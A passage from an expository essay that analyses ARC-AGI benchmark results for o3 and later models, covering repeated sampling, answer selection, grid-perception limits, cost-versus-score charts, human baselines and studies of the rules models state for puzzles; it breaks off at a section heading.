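The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it solved 41 percent of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 1.9 and 2.9 percent, respectively. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, too few for an official score.

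OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, so the public never used the system that scored 87.5 percent. The released model had less computation available per answer, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the web. Because all of these things differed at once, the drop from 75.7 to 53 percent does not measure how much the ARC training contributed to the preview's score.

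### Why more attempts help

Extra computation can let a model reason for longer, giving it time to notice a mistake and try another idea. It can also let the model make more attempts. If a model has a 40 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, two attempts both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one succeeds 64 percent of the time. With k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6ᵏ, which is 92 percent for five attempts and over 99 percent for ten.

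In practice, a second attempt helps less, because some puzzles are harder than others. If a model always solves 40 percent of the puzzles and never solves the rest, a second attempt adds nothing. If it has a 70 percent chance on half of them and a 10 percent chance on the other half, it averages 40 percent on the first attempt and 55 percent with two. The same effect appears in the online workers' results. They solved 47.8 percent of the evaluation puzzles on the first attempt. Two attempts would have brought them to 73 percent if the attempts were independent and the puzzles equally hard, but they reached only 60.2 percent, even though they knew their first answer was wrong when they tried again.

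### Choosing among the answers

A system that makes 1,024 attempts still has to choose which two answers to submit. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem of choosing in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They then tried to pick out the correct answers, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model rate them all. Over the same range, the share of problems for which the best method picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

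Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. Suppose the correct grid appears in 20 percent of attempts and two wrong grids appear in 30 and 25 percent. More attempts then make it more likely that both wrong grids get more votes than the correct one. Replacing the vote with a panel of AI judges doesn't necessarily help, since the judges can make the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns developers not to assume that a majority of judges converges on the truth.

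The problem largely disappears when a computer can check each answer. Brown and colleagues also had a model fix faults in real software, where the software's own tests could check each fix. The share of faults it fixed rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250.

An ARC puzzle's examples can serve as such a test if the solver writes its rule as a program, as the coding agents in the 2026 contest did. If one program in a thousand is correct, 1,024 attempts have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one correct one, and the examples will eliminate nearly all the wrong ones. A wrong program can still fit three or four examples by accident.

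Six months before the o3 announcement, Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, applied this method to an ordinary model. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 programs per puzzle and then about 3,000 revisions of the most promising ones. The system chose its answers by a vote among the programs that fitted the examples. It solved 50 percent of a sample of public evaluation puzzles with three submissions per puzzle, and 48 percent with two. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. GPT-4o answering directly solved 9 percent of the public set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

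Jeremy Berman did something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 14 percent of the semi-private puzzles unaided. Berman's system wrote up to 500 programs per puzzle, tested them on the examples and used the best as starting points for new ones. According to ARC Prize, it solved 53.6 percent.

Neither result shows how o3 chose its answers, and OpenAI did not explain how 1,024 attempts became a submission. The preview reasoned in ordinary language. A computer cannot test a rule written in words by running it on the examples, so a model would have had to judge whether the rule fitted them.

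### A new ability or a very large search?

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report on the result, called it "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He thought older language models could only retrieve memorised procedures, whereas o3 could recombine them into a new one for a puzzle it had never seen. He did not consider o3 a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

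Chollet's best evidence is that the score had barely risen in four years, even as models grew larger. He also said that GPT-4 could not have matched o3's results with any amount of extra computation. Greenblatt's experiment shows that extra computation could help older models more than this suggests, but it also partly supports Chollet. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70 percent, while o3 passed that level with six attempts. The comparison is rough because each of o3's attempts was much longer than one of GPT-4o's and the two systems solved different sets of puzzles.

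Chollet also reported that many of the low-cost contest entries, combined, could solve 81 percent of the private puzzles. This weakens his interpretation, because it means narrow systems could also score close to o3.

Pfister and Jud attributed o3's score to "massive trialling" of combinations of known operations. They pointed out that solving an ARC puzzle always involves finding a combination of simple grid operations, and that the solver can test any number of candidates before submitting, which few other problems allow. On an unfamiliar coffee machine, for example, pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink. Success at ARC through trial and error would therefore be little evidence of ability on problems where mistakes have consequences.

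They make a good case about the test but have less evidence about o3. They had no access to its reasoning, so they relied on its high cost and on Chollet's guess that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning. The score with six attempts is hard to explain by brute force. An attempt of 56,000 tokens can include many ideas, but ARC Prize had estimated that a blind search would need to try more than 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the benchmark. If o3 was searching, something must have guided it to promising ideas, and such guidance is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Trialling better explains the extra 12 points that o3 gained from its other 1,018 attempts.

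### Trouble with large grids

A third explanation is that earlier models failed mainly because they could not read the puzzles. Language models usually receive an ARC grid as rows of digits. Two vertically adjacent cells may be 60 tokens apart in the text, which makes even a square harder to recognise.

Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted the public evaluation puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 performed well on the smallest puzzles but poorly above about 512 cells, while o3 handled up to about 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle that many can suddenly solve many more puzzles, even if its reasoning has improved only a little.

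Larger puzzles do not seem to need harder reasoning, since people's success hardly depended on size, according to Bober-Irizar's analysis of data from LeGris and colleagues. o3 did better than the average person on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

Bober-Irizar also tested o1-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, on enlarged versions of 39 puzzles it had solved. He doubled every row and column, which made the grids four times as large but left the rule essentially unchanged. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles. Some of that drop could be luck, since models don't solve the same puzzles every time. But o1-mini had solved 57 puzzles in an earlier test and then solved 39 of them again, or about two thirds. At that rate, it should have solved about 27 of the enlarged ones.

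This is good evidence that grid size held o1-mini back. Bober-Irizar had no access to o3, so the only evidence that size explains o3's gain is the pattern in o3's scores. The experiment also can't show whether o1-mini misread large grids or made mistakes while writing them out.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on three other sets of visual puzzles, with models that accept images. A model first described each picture separately, so that the descriptions could not hint at the rule, and then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions to help it. Models did significantly better this way than with the pictures alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair came close to the strong model's own score.

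Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80 percent of failures to perception. Better perception would probably fix a smaller share, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. A model that misread a picture might have failed to find the rule even if it had read the picture correctly.

If ARC is supposed to measure reasoning, difficulty in reading digits is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. On that view, ARC scores understated the reasoning of older models and exaggerated o3's improvement over them. One could also argue that a general intelligence should cope with an awkward format. People would also find the puzzles much harder as lists of digits, but a determined person could draw the grids on paper.

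These explanations are compatible. A model that reads grids accurately proposes better rules and makes fewer mistakes when checking them, so it gains more from each attempt. Asking o3 for its rules is a more direct way to find out what it had learned, and *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) did this with the released version.

### Time limits for people and machines

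Psychologists face a milder version of the same problem when they set time limits, because the limit affects whether a test rewards speed or persistence. LeGris and colleagues set no limit for individual puzzles and noted that time pressure might have changed the averages. Their participants took 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation puzzles.

A time limit doesn't restrict a machine's thinking in the same way as a person's. o3 made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle in under 14 minutes, about ten times as long as it took to make six, presumably because many ran in parallel. At the cheaper, six-attempt setting, it was faster than the online workers. But it was much less cost-efficient than people, whom ARC Prize had paid about $5 per puzzle. A human equivalent of the expensive setting would be a thousand people working separately on the same puzzle while someone else chose which two answers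 to submit.

An AI test therefore needs a limit on total computation, which the ARC contests impose by fixing which chips entrants use and for how many hours. For its public leaderboard, ARC Prize set a limit of $10,000 per run. The run that scored 75.7 percent qualified, but the one that scored 87.5 percent did not.

### Plotting scores against cost

Before o3 appeared, ARC Prize had argued that a single score is not objective when the amount of computation can vary. Testers can instead run a model at several levels of effort and plot its score against its cost per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such charts, in which a line connects one model's results at different reasoning levels.

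Costs vary so much that these charts usually have a logarithmic cost axis, where each step multiplies the cost by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, points out that this scale makes the returns look better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means that each extra point costs more than the one before, even though it looks like steady progress.

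o3's two scores are an extreme example. Going from 6 to 1,024 attempts is about 7.4 doublings, which together added 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. At the December 2025 prices, the cheaper setting cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved. The expensive setting solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each.

A curve can also show how a new model improves on an older one. The new model may reach the same scores for less money, gain more from each doubling, or level off at a higher score. If the only change is higher spending, its results will lie further along the old curve. Within a few months, the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose from about 32 percent for o1, o3's predecessor, to 87.5 percent for o3, but ARC Prize had not tested the two models at the same cost. The expensive o3 setting used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest o1 setting.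 Ord thought that o3 was probably better than o1 at equal cost, but that the published results were only weak evidence of this.

Cost per puzzle is an imperfect measure of computation. Estimates of o3's cost per puzzle rose tenfold and then fell again, while the number of tokens stayed the same. Token counts are therefore better for comparing runs of one model, but they are less useful for comparing different models, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Neither measure includes the computation used in training. Pfister and Jud pointed out that ARC's limits on computation leave it out too.

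### Does falling cost answer the objection?

By February 2026, three models had passed the preview's best score for a tiny fraction of its cost, according to Vahdati and colleagues:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
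| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 |

In January 2025, Ord guessed that AI systems would take up to six years to exceed 88 percent at the same cost as human labour. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in just over a year, if human labour costs the $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize paid.

Vahdati and colleagues report that costs fell 390-fold from o3 to GPT-5.2, but attribute much of the fall to less parallel sampling. The number of attempts supports this explanation. The o3 preview made 171 times as many attempts at its expensive setting as at its cheaper one, and dividing 390 by 171 leaves a factor of only 2.3. Compared with o3 at the cheaper setting, GPT-5.2 Pro costs a little less than half as much per puzzle and scores 15 points higher.

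The fall in cost removes the practical objection that such systems are too expensive to use. Whether it also answers Pfister and Jud's objection depends on why the cost fell. Cheaper chips or lower prices would reduce the cost of the same trial and error without making it any more intelligent. A model that needs fewer attempts, however, must be finding the rule more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot be doing anything like what o3 did at its expensive setting, because generating 57 million tokens for $1.88 would require a price of only about three cents per million.

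Later models may need fewer attempts because they reason better, or because they have had more practice with ARC puzzles. Training on such puzzles moves computation from the test to the months before it, so the cost per puzzle leaves that computation out. NVARC's developers did this openly by preparing their synthetic puzzles in advance. Falling costs therefore weaken the claim that high scores come from making huge numbers of attempts, but they are no evidence against the claim that the scores come from practice. Claude Opus 4.6, the cheapest of the three newer systems, is one of the models reported to have trained on ARC-AGI-1's published puzzles.

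## What rules models give for the puzzles they solve

A model can produce the right grid without having found the rule that the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, measured how often this happens by asking o3 and two other models to write down their rules. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

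The new title refers to the distinction in cognitive science between *performance* and *competence*. Performance is what a test-taker does, such as solving 77 percent of the items, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is meant to measure. Performance can be higher than competence if someone has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test, or lower if they calculate well but can't read the small print.

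### The ConceptARC tasks

The researchers used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks in total.

OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one attempt at each task and had to return both a rule and a grid. They received the grids as rows of digits, one digit for each colour, in the text condition and as pictures in the image condition. In some runs they could also write and run Python programs. The human results came from the 2023 study, in which online workers saw the puzzles as pictures.

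The team sorted the rules into three classes:

- *Intended* rules match the concept the designers had in mind.
- *Unintended* rules fit all the examples but rely on some other pattern.
- *Incorrect* rules fail on the examples.

One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed any disagreements. To check the method, four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8 percent of the rules. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. This is good agreement for a judgement of this kind, though the annotators could probably often tell from the wording whether a person or a model had written a rule.

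### Right answers from other rules

With text input and medium effort, o3 solved 77.1 percent of the tasks without Python and 75.6 percent with it, compared with 73 percent for people. It gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 32 percent of its correct answers without Python and about 27 percent with it. With Python, Gemini did so for about the same share of its correct answers as o3, and Claude for 19 percent. People did so for 7 percent of theirs.

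In one puzzle, the top and bottom shapes disappear and the others stay. A human participant gave exactly this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encodes their colour, and remove the first two, even though the colour numbers are arbitrary labels. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

Other shortcuts did not depend on the digits. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for every test grid of the puzzle, because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, but it would fail if a thin shape lay on top of a solid one. On puzzles about stacked shapes, 71 percent of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with about 30 percent on average across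 all concepts.

The researchers acknowledge that an unintended rule that fits the examples isn't a mistake, because a solver cannot know which rule the designer chose. But unintended rules were less successful on the test grids. According to the paper, o3 produced the right grid about 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were almost identical. Models may have used unintended rules mainly in harder puzzles, but their grids nearly always followed the rules they had stated, so wrong grids usually resulted from the rules themselves.

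### Wrong answers from the right rule

Accuracy fell sharply when the tasks were presented as images. Without Python, no model solved more than 7 percent of the tasks, and with Python the best score was o3's 29.2 percent. The models gave the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The table shows the results at medium effort with Python, and its figures for intended rules include those that came with a wrong grid.

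| | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule from text, and understated how often all three models found it from images. When o3 was given images instead of text, its accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones fell by only 17 points. Ranking models by accuracy can also be misleading. With text, o3 solved 20 percentage points more tasks than Claude, but the two found the intended rule about equally often.

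Many of the failures with images came from misreading the images. The researchers found visual errors in about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. Typically, the model got the size of the grid wrong, put a shape slightly out of place or assigned a colour the wrong number. These errors may also have made some of the rules wrong.

### How far the comparison with people holds

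People worked from pictures, so they could not have sorted colours by number. Someone who had to solve the puzzles as lists of digits might take the same shortcuts as the models. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this, but say they are arguing against the assumption that a high score on the text version demonstrates human-like abstraction.

The image results are slight evidence that the shortcuts came from presenting the puzzles as digits. Gemini gave an unintended rule for 57 of its 290 correct answers with text but for only 1 of 28 with images. But o3's share hardly changed, at 21 percent with text and 19 percent with images, perhaps because it used Python to turn the images back into numbers.

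The figure of 7 percent for people is also less certain than it looks. The researchers could not classify 19 percent of the rules given with people's correct answers, because the participant had written nothing useful or the rule was unclear. If all of those answers relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91 percent of the rules they could classify were as intended. The true gap is probably large, but its size cannot be determined from this study. The 2023 study also has no rules for people's wrong answers, where one would expect most of their bad rules to be.

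A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. The researchers compared rules with grids, and the two matched in 92 to 98 percent of cases with text input. The rules are therefore unlikely to be unrelated to the answers, but a model could still find the grid in one way and then write a rule to fit it. The rules also vary from run to run. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. The overall percentages stayed stable, so the results describe a model's tendencies better than its method on any particular puzzle.

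### Replacing the digits with symbols

If models rely on the digits, replacing the digits should lower their scores even though the puzzles stay the same. In an appendix, Beger and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, on the public evaluation puzzles of both static ARC tests. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and ran each version twice.

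| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The average score fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 8 points, about a third of the model's score, on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which training on ARC puzzles had made the model's skill depend on the usual digits. Separately, Chollet and colleagues found evidence of such familiarity when a model used ARC's colour code even though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

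The drop could have other causes. Tables of digits are common in many kinds of data, so even a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle might read them more reliably than tables of punctuation marks. Symbols can also bring distracting associations. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote simple additions in a code in which words stood for the digits. When the coded sum read as a question about the capital of France, some reasoning models answered "Paris". Punctuation marks are presumably less distracting than words like these.

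Changing which digit stands for which colour would help to separate these explanations, because the model would still be reading digits but the usual colour code would no longer apply. If its score stayed high, its trouble with symbols would probably come from difficulty reading them.

GPT-5.2 still solved about 65 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual digits, more than online workers had solved on their first attempt. Most of the model's score on that test therefore did not depend on the digits, whatever caused the drop.

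### The dispute over letter strings

Psychologists had already argued about this kind of check. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet.

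Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in its training data. They gave it a shuffled alphabet beginning x y l k w b, printed at the top of each problem, and made each step two letters long, so x y l k becomes x y l b. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 percent on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students still did well. The two types it could still solve required only deleting or rearranging the given letters.

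Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across the alphabets, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell. On the hardest problems, people and models did badly with every alphabet.

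Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet adds a second task. To move two steps forward, a solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 run code, it used the code to look up letters' positions and did about as well as people. They also found that 46 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule, similar to the 39 percent for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

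The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve these analogies under favourable conditions, so its earlier failures did not come from an inability to grasp them. The reply's case that trouble with counting caused those failures is weaker. The researchers had told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, which may have helped as much as the code did. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that models could mostly name the next or previous letter in the altered alphabets.

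Lewis and Mitchell's other experiment used number puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices. GPT-4 scored 81 percent with digits and 79 percent when symbols replaced them. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position lowered its score to 48 percent, while people did slightly better. GPT-4 could nearly always locate the blank, so it had not simply misread the puzzle. A model can therefore handle new symbols but depend heavily on some other feature of the format, and a researcher who changes only the symbols would miss that dependence.

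An altered test is informative only if the alteration does not make the reasoning harder. Testing people on both versions is a good but incomplete safeguard, because a change that makes the test no harder for people may still make it harder for a model, for reasons unrelated to analogy.

### Models from 2026

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are all old by now, and newer models might state better rules. Researchers have since tested 2026 models in other ways. In PotARCin, which has models use each rule in several ways, Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule but failed another task on the same puzzle. Its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21 percent of the time on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 17 percent on new ones. They see this as a sign that the models had not fully understood the rules. But each task took place in a fresh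 conversation, so a model may simply have come up with a different rule the second time.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten for 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 percent. An ordinary ARC puzzle has only a few test grids, so a model with a partly correct rule will often get full marks.

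Some of these failures may be slips. A model that has the right rule but a 10 percent chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten grids only 35 percent of the time. The researchers also suspected that three examples were too few to exclude partial rules. When they gave a small network trained only on these puzzles 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, its accuracy rose from 18 to 77 percent. The extra examples excluded more wrong rules, but they also gave the network more practice.

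The same study also has evidence that does not depend on models' self-reports. The researchers recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared this with its activity for two other puzzles, one that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that required a different operation. The activity was more similar for the puzzle with the same operation 73 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent, and 72 percent of the time when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model apparently represents "move" or "recolour" similarly across quite different puzzles, though nobody has shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

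In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers, including the human ones for which the ConceptARC study had no rules. They started from a correct program for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and had a language model propose small edits. If an edited program produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or model had given, they kept it as a possible explanation of the mistake. They found such programs for about half of the human errors they examined, and for between 51 and 63 percent of the errors of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

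In one puzzle, the least common shape turns red and the others turn blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Rules that fit only some of the examples were common among both people and models. The reconstructed programs also tended to be simpler than the correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for their method's tendency to shorten programs. People therefore often adopt bad rules, even though few of their correct answers rest on one.

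LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers could recognise the errors of GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, when it was less accurate than people. They did little better than chance on the errors of Qwen3.5-27B and of GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. This comparison covered only 56 puzzles, so it could have missed subtle differences. Across all 400 training puzzles, the models' success rates correlated .30 to .34 with people's, but .49 to .82 with one another's. The stronger models made mistakes much like people's, but often on puzzles that people found easier.

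## General-purpose models on ARC-AGI-2 and knowledge of the puzzle format

Even before o3, weaknesses in ARC-AGI-1 made high scores hard to interpret. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20 percent of the private puzzles, but that year's entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by trying huge numbers of small programs. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, nearly half of the test may therefore have been open to brute force. Four contests also used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team that keeps whatever changes raise its score will gradually fit its system to those puzzles, even though each score reveals very little about them.

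### Puzzles that combine several rules

Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Many puzzles in the first version had a single rule, such as "objects fall down", which a search program can find quickly if its list of operations includes the right one. The new puzzles combine rules in several ways:

- *Several rules at once.* In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each one into the hole that has its shape.
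- *Steps that depend on earlier steps.* The place of each new object depends on where the last one went, so the solver has to work through the whole sequence.
- *Rules that depend on context.* Shapes may stack up on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- *Symbols that the puzzle defines.* A coloured rectangle with two holes may mean that every shape with two holes should take that colour.

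Such combinations greatly increase the computation that blind search needs, because the number of possible programs multiplies with every step. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 two-step programs but 10 billion five-step programs.

The redesign lowered the scores of older search programs. The 2020 winner solved 17.0 percent of the semi-private puzzles in the first version and 1.6 percent in the second. Search could still solve some puzzles, as AlexNot's later score on the public evaluation set shows.

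### Which human score is the fair comparison

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, mostly in San Diego, between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 at a time worked at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts.

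This two-person rule is the source of the 100 percent that ARC Prize lists as the human score. Several other figures are in circulation, and they count different things:

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Success rate after selection, averaged by puzzle |
| 66% | Success rate after selection, counting every attempt at a test grid |
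| 62% | Success rate on all 1,848 test grids tried out, including those of rejected puzzles |
| 60% | The average test-taker, as ARC Prize gives it |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private puzzles |

The last figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online essay that calls ARC Prize's leaderboard misleading. The leaderboard's human score of 98 percent for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who had tried all 100 private puzzles. The 100 percent for ARC-AGI-2 is not any one person's score, and the essay's writer knows of nobody who has solved all 120 semi-private puzzles. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of them. ARC Prize had said that 9 or 10 people typically tried each puzzle, which gives a success rate of at most 53 percent. The estimate is sensitive to that number and would rise to 60 percent if eight people tried each puzzle on average.

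The two-person rule also admits some puzzles that most people can't solve. If one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that two or more succeed is 1 − (8/9)⁹ − (8/9)⁸, or about 26 percent.

People might have done better under other conditions. ARC Prize counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had a fixed time and earned $5 for each success, so they could earn the most by abandoning hard puzzles early.

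An AI system's score is best compared with one person's, because the system has to solve all the puzzles itself. For an ordinary person, any estimate from about 53 to 66 percent is defensible. The panel's 100 percent shows that people can solve the puzzles, much as coverage shows what a model can solve in many attempts. There is no score for an able, well-paid person with plenty of time.

None of the background factors that ARC Prize recorded for its human participants, including occupation, programming skill and experience with mathematics, was clearly related to performance. *ARC-AGI-2* takes this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving. But people with more education usually do better on Raven's matrices, another test of fluid intelligence, so one would expect some similar relation here. It may not have appeared because the participants were too similar to one another or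 described their own skills too roughly.

### From 3 percent to 96

In May 2025, no model scored above 3.0 percent on the semi-private puzzles, and the test's designers regard scores below 5 percent as noise. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model without added software in early December was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50 percent the same month. Vahdati and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length than the ordinary Gemini, reached 84.6 percent in February 2026, at a cost of $13.62 per puzzle.

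| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | – |
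| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

The last three scores come from results ARC Prize had published by 20 November 2026. Each of the 120 puzzles is worth about 0.8 points, so the gap between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 is two or three puzzles. After Deep Think's result, the essayist who discussed the human baseline predicted that no system would ever pass 95 percent.

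More computation per answer cannot explain the whole rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro for 15 cents more per puzzle. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the newer model also did significantly better on a separate collection of tests, where the two used about the same number of tokens. Something in the model had changed. It may have become better at reasoning in general, or it may have had more practice with similar puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues say that scores alone cannot separate these explanations.

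### Refinement loops around commercial models

The first system to pass 50 percent in ARC Prize's own tests was software from a company called Poetiq that runs an existing model, Gemini 3 Pro, in a refinement loop. The loop raised the score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The score therefore rose about four points for each doubling of cost. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle.

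Other developers built the same kind of loop. Jeremy Berman's 2025 system evolves rules written in English, and Eric Pang's system writes Python programs and builds up a library of useful pieces of code.

A loop like this uses ability that the model already has. The software doesn't propose rules itself, so Gemini 3 Pro must sometimes have been able to produce the right rule for puzzles it failed in a single run. But the software needs a puzzle's examples to check each rule against, and the loops that ARC Prize examined in 2025 were specific to their domain.

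Poetiq later reported a score of 75 percent with GPT-5.2, outside ARC Prize's official test. The company stressed that GPT-5.2 had received no special training, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, while one observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC. Both can be right, since the adaptation was in the software rather than in the model. ARC Prize now asks for general-purpose systems on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where it verifies only scores on the semi-private sets of the two static tests.

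Commercial models also refine their answers without outside software. Chollet and colleagues found passages in which Claude Opus 4.5 detected that its solution broke one of the puzzle's constraints and looked for another. They expected developers to build the best refinement methods into the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro soon outscored Poetiq's first system by 23 points at about a thirtieth of the cost, though Google may have achieved that without building in such methods.

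### The colour code

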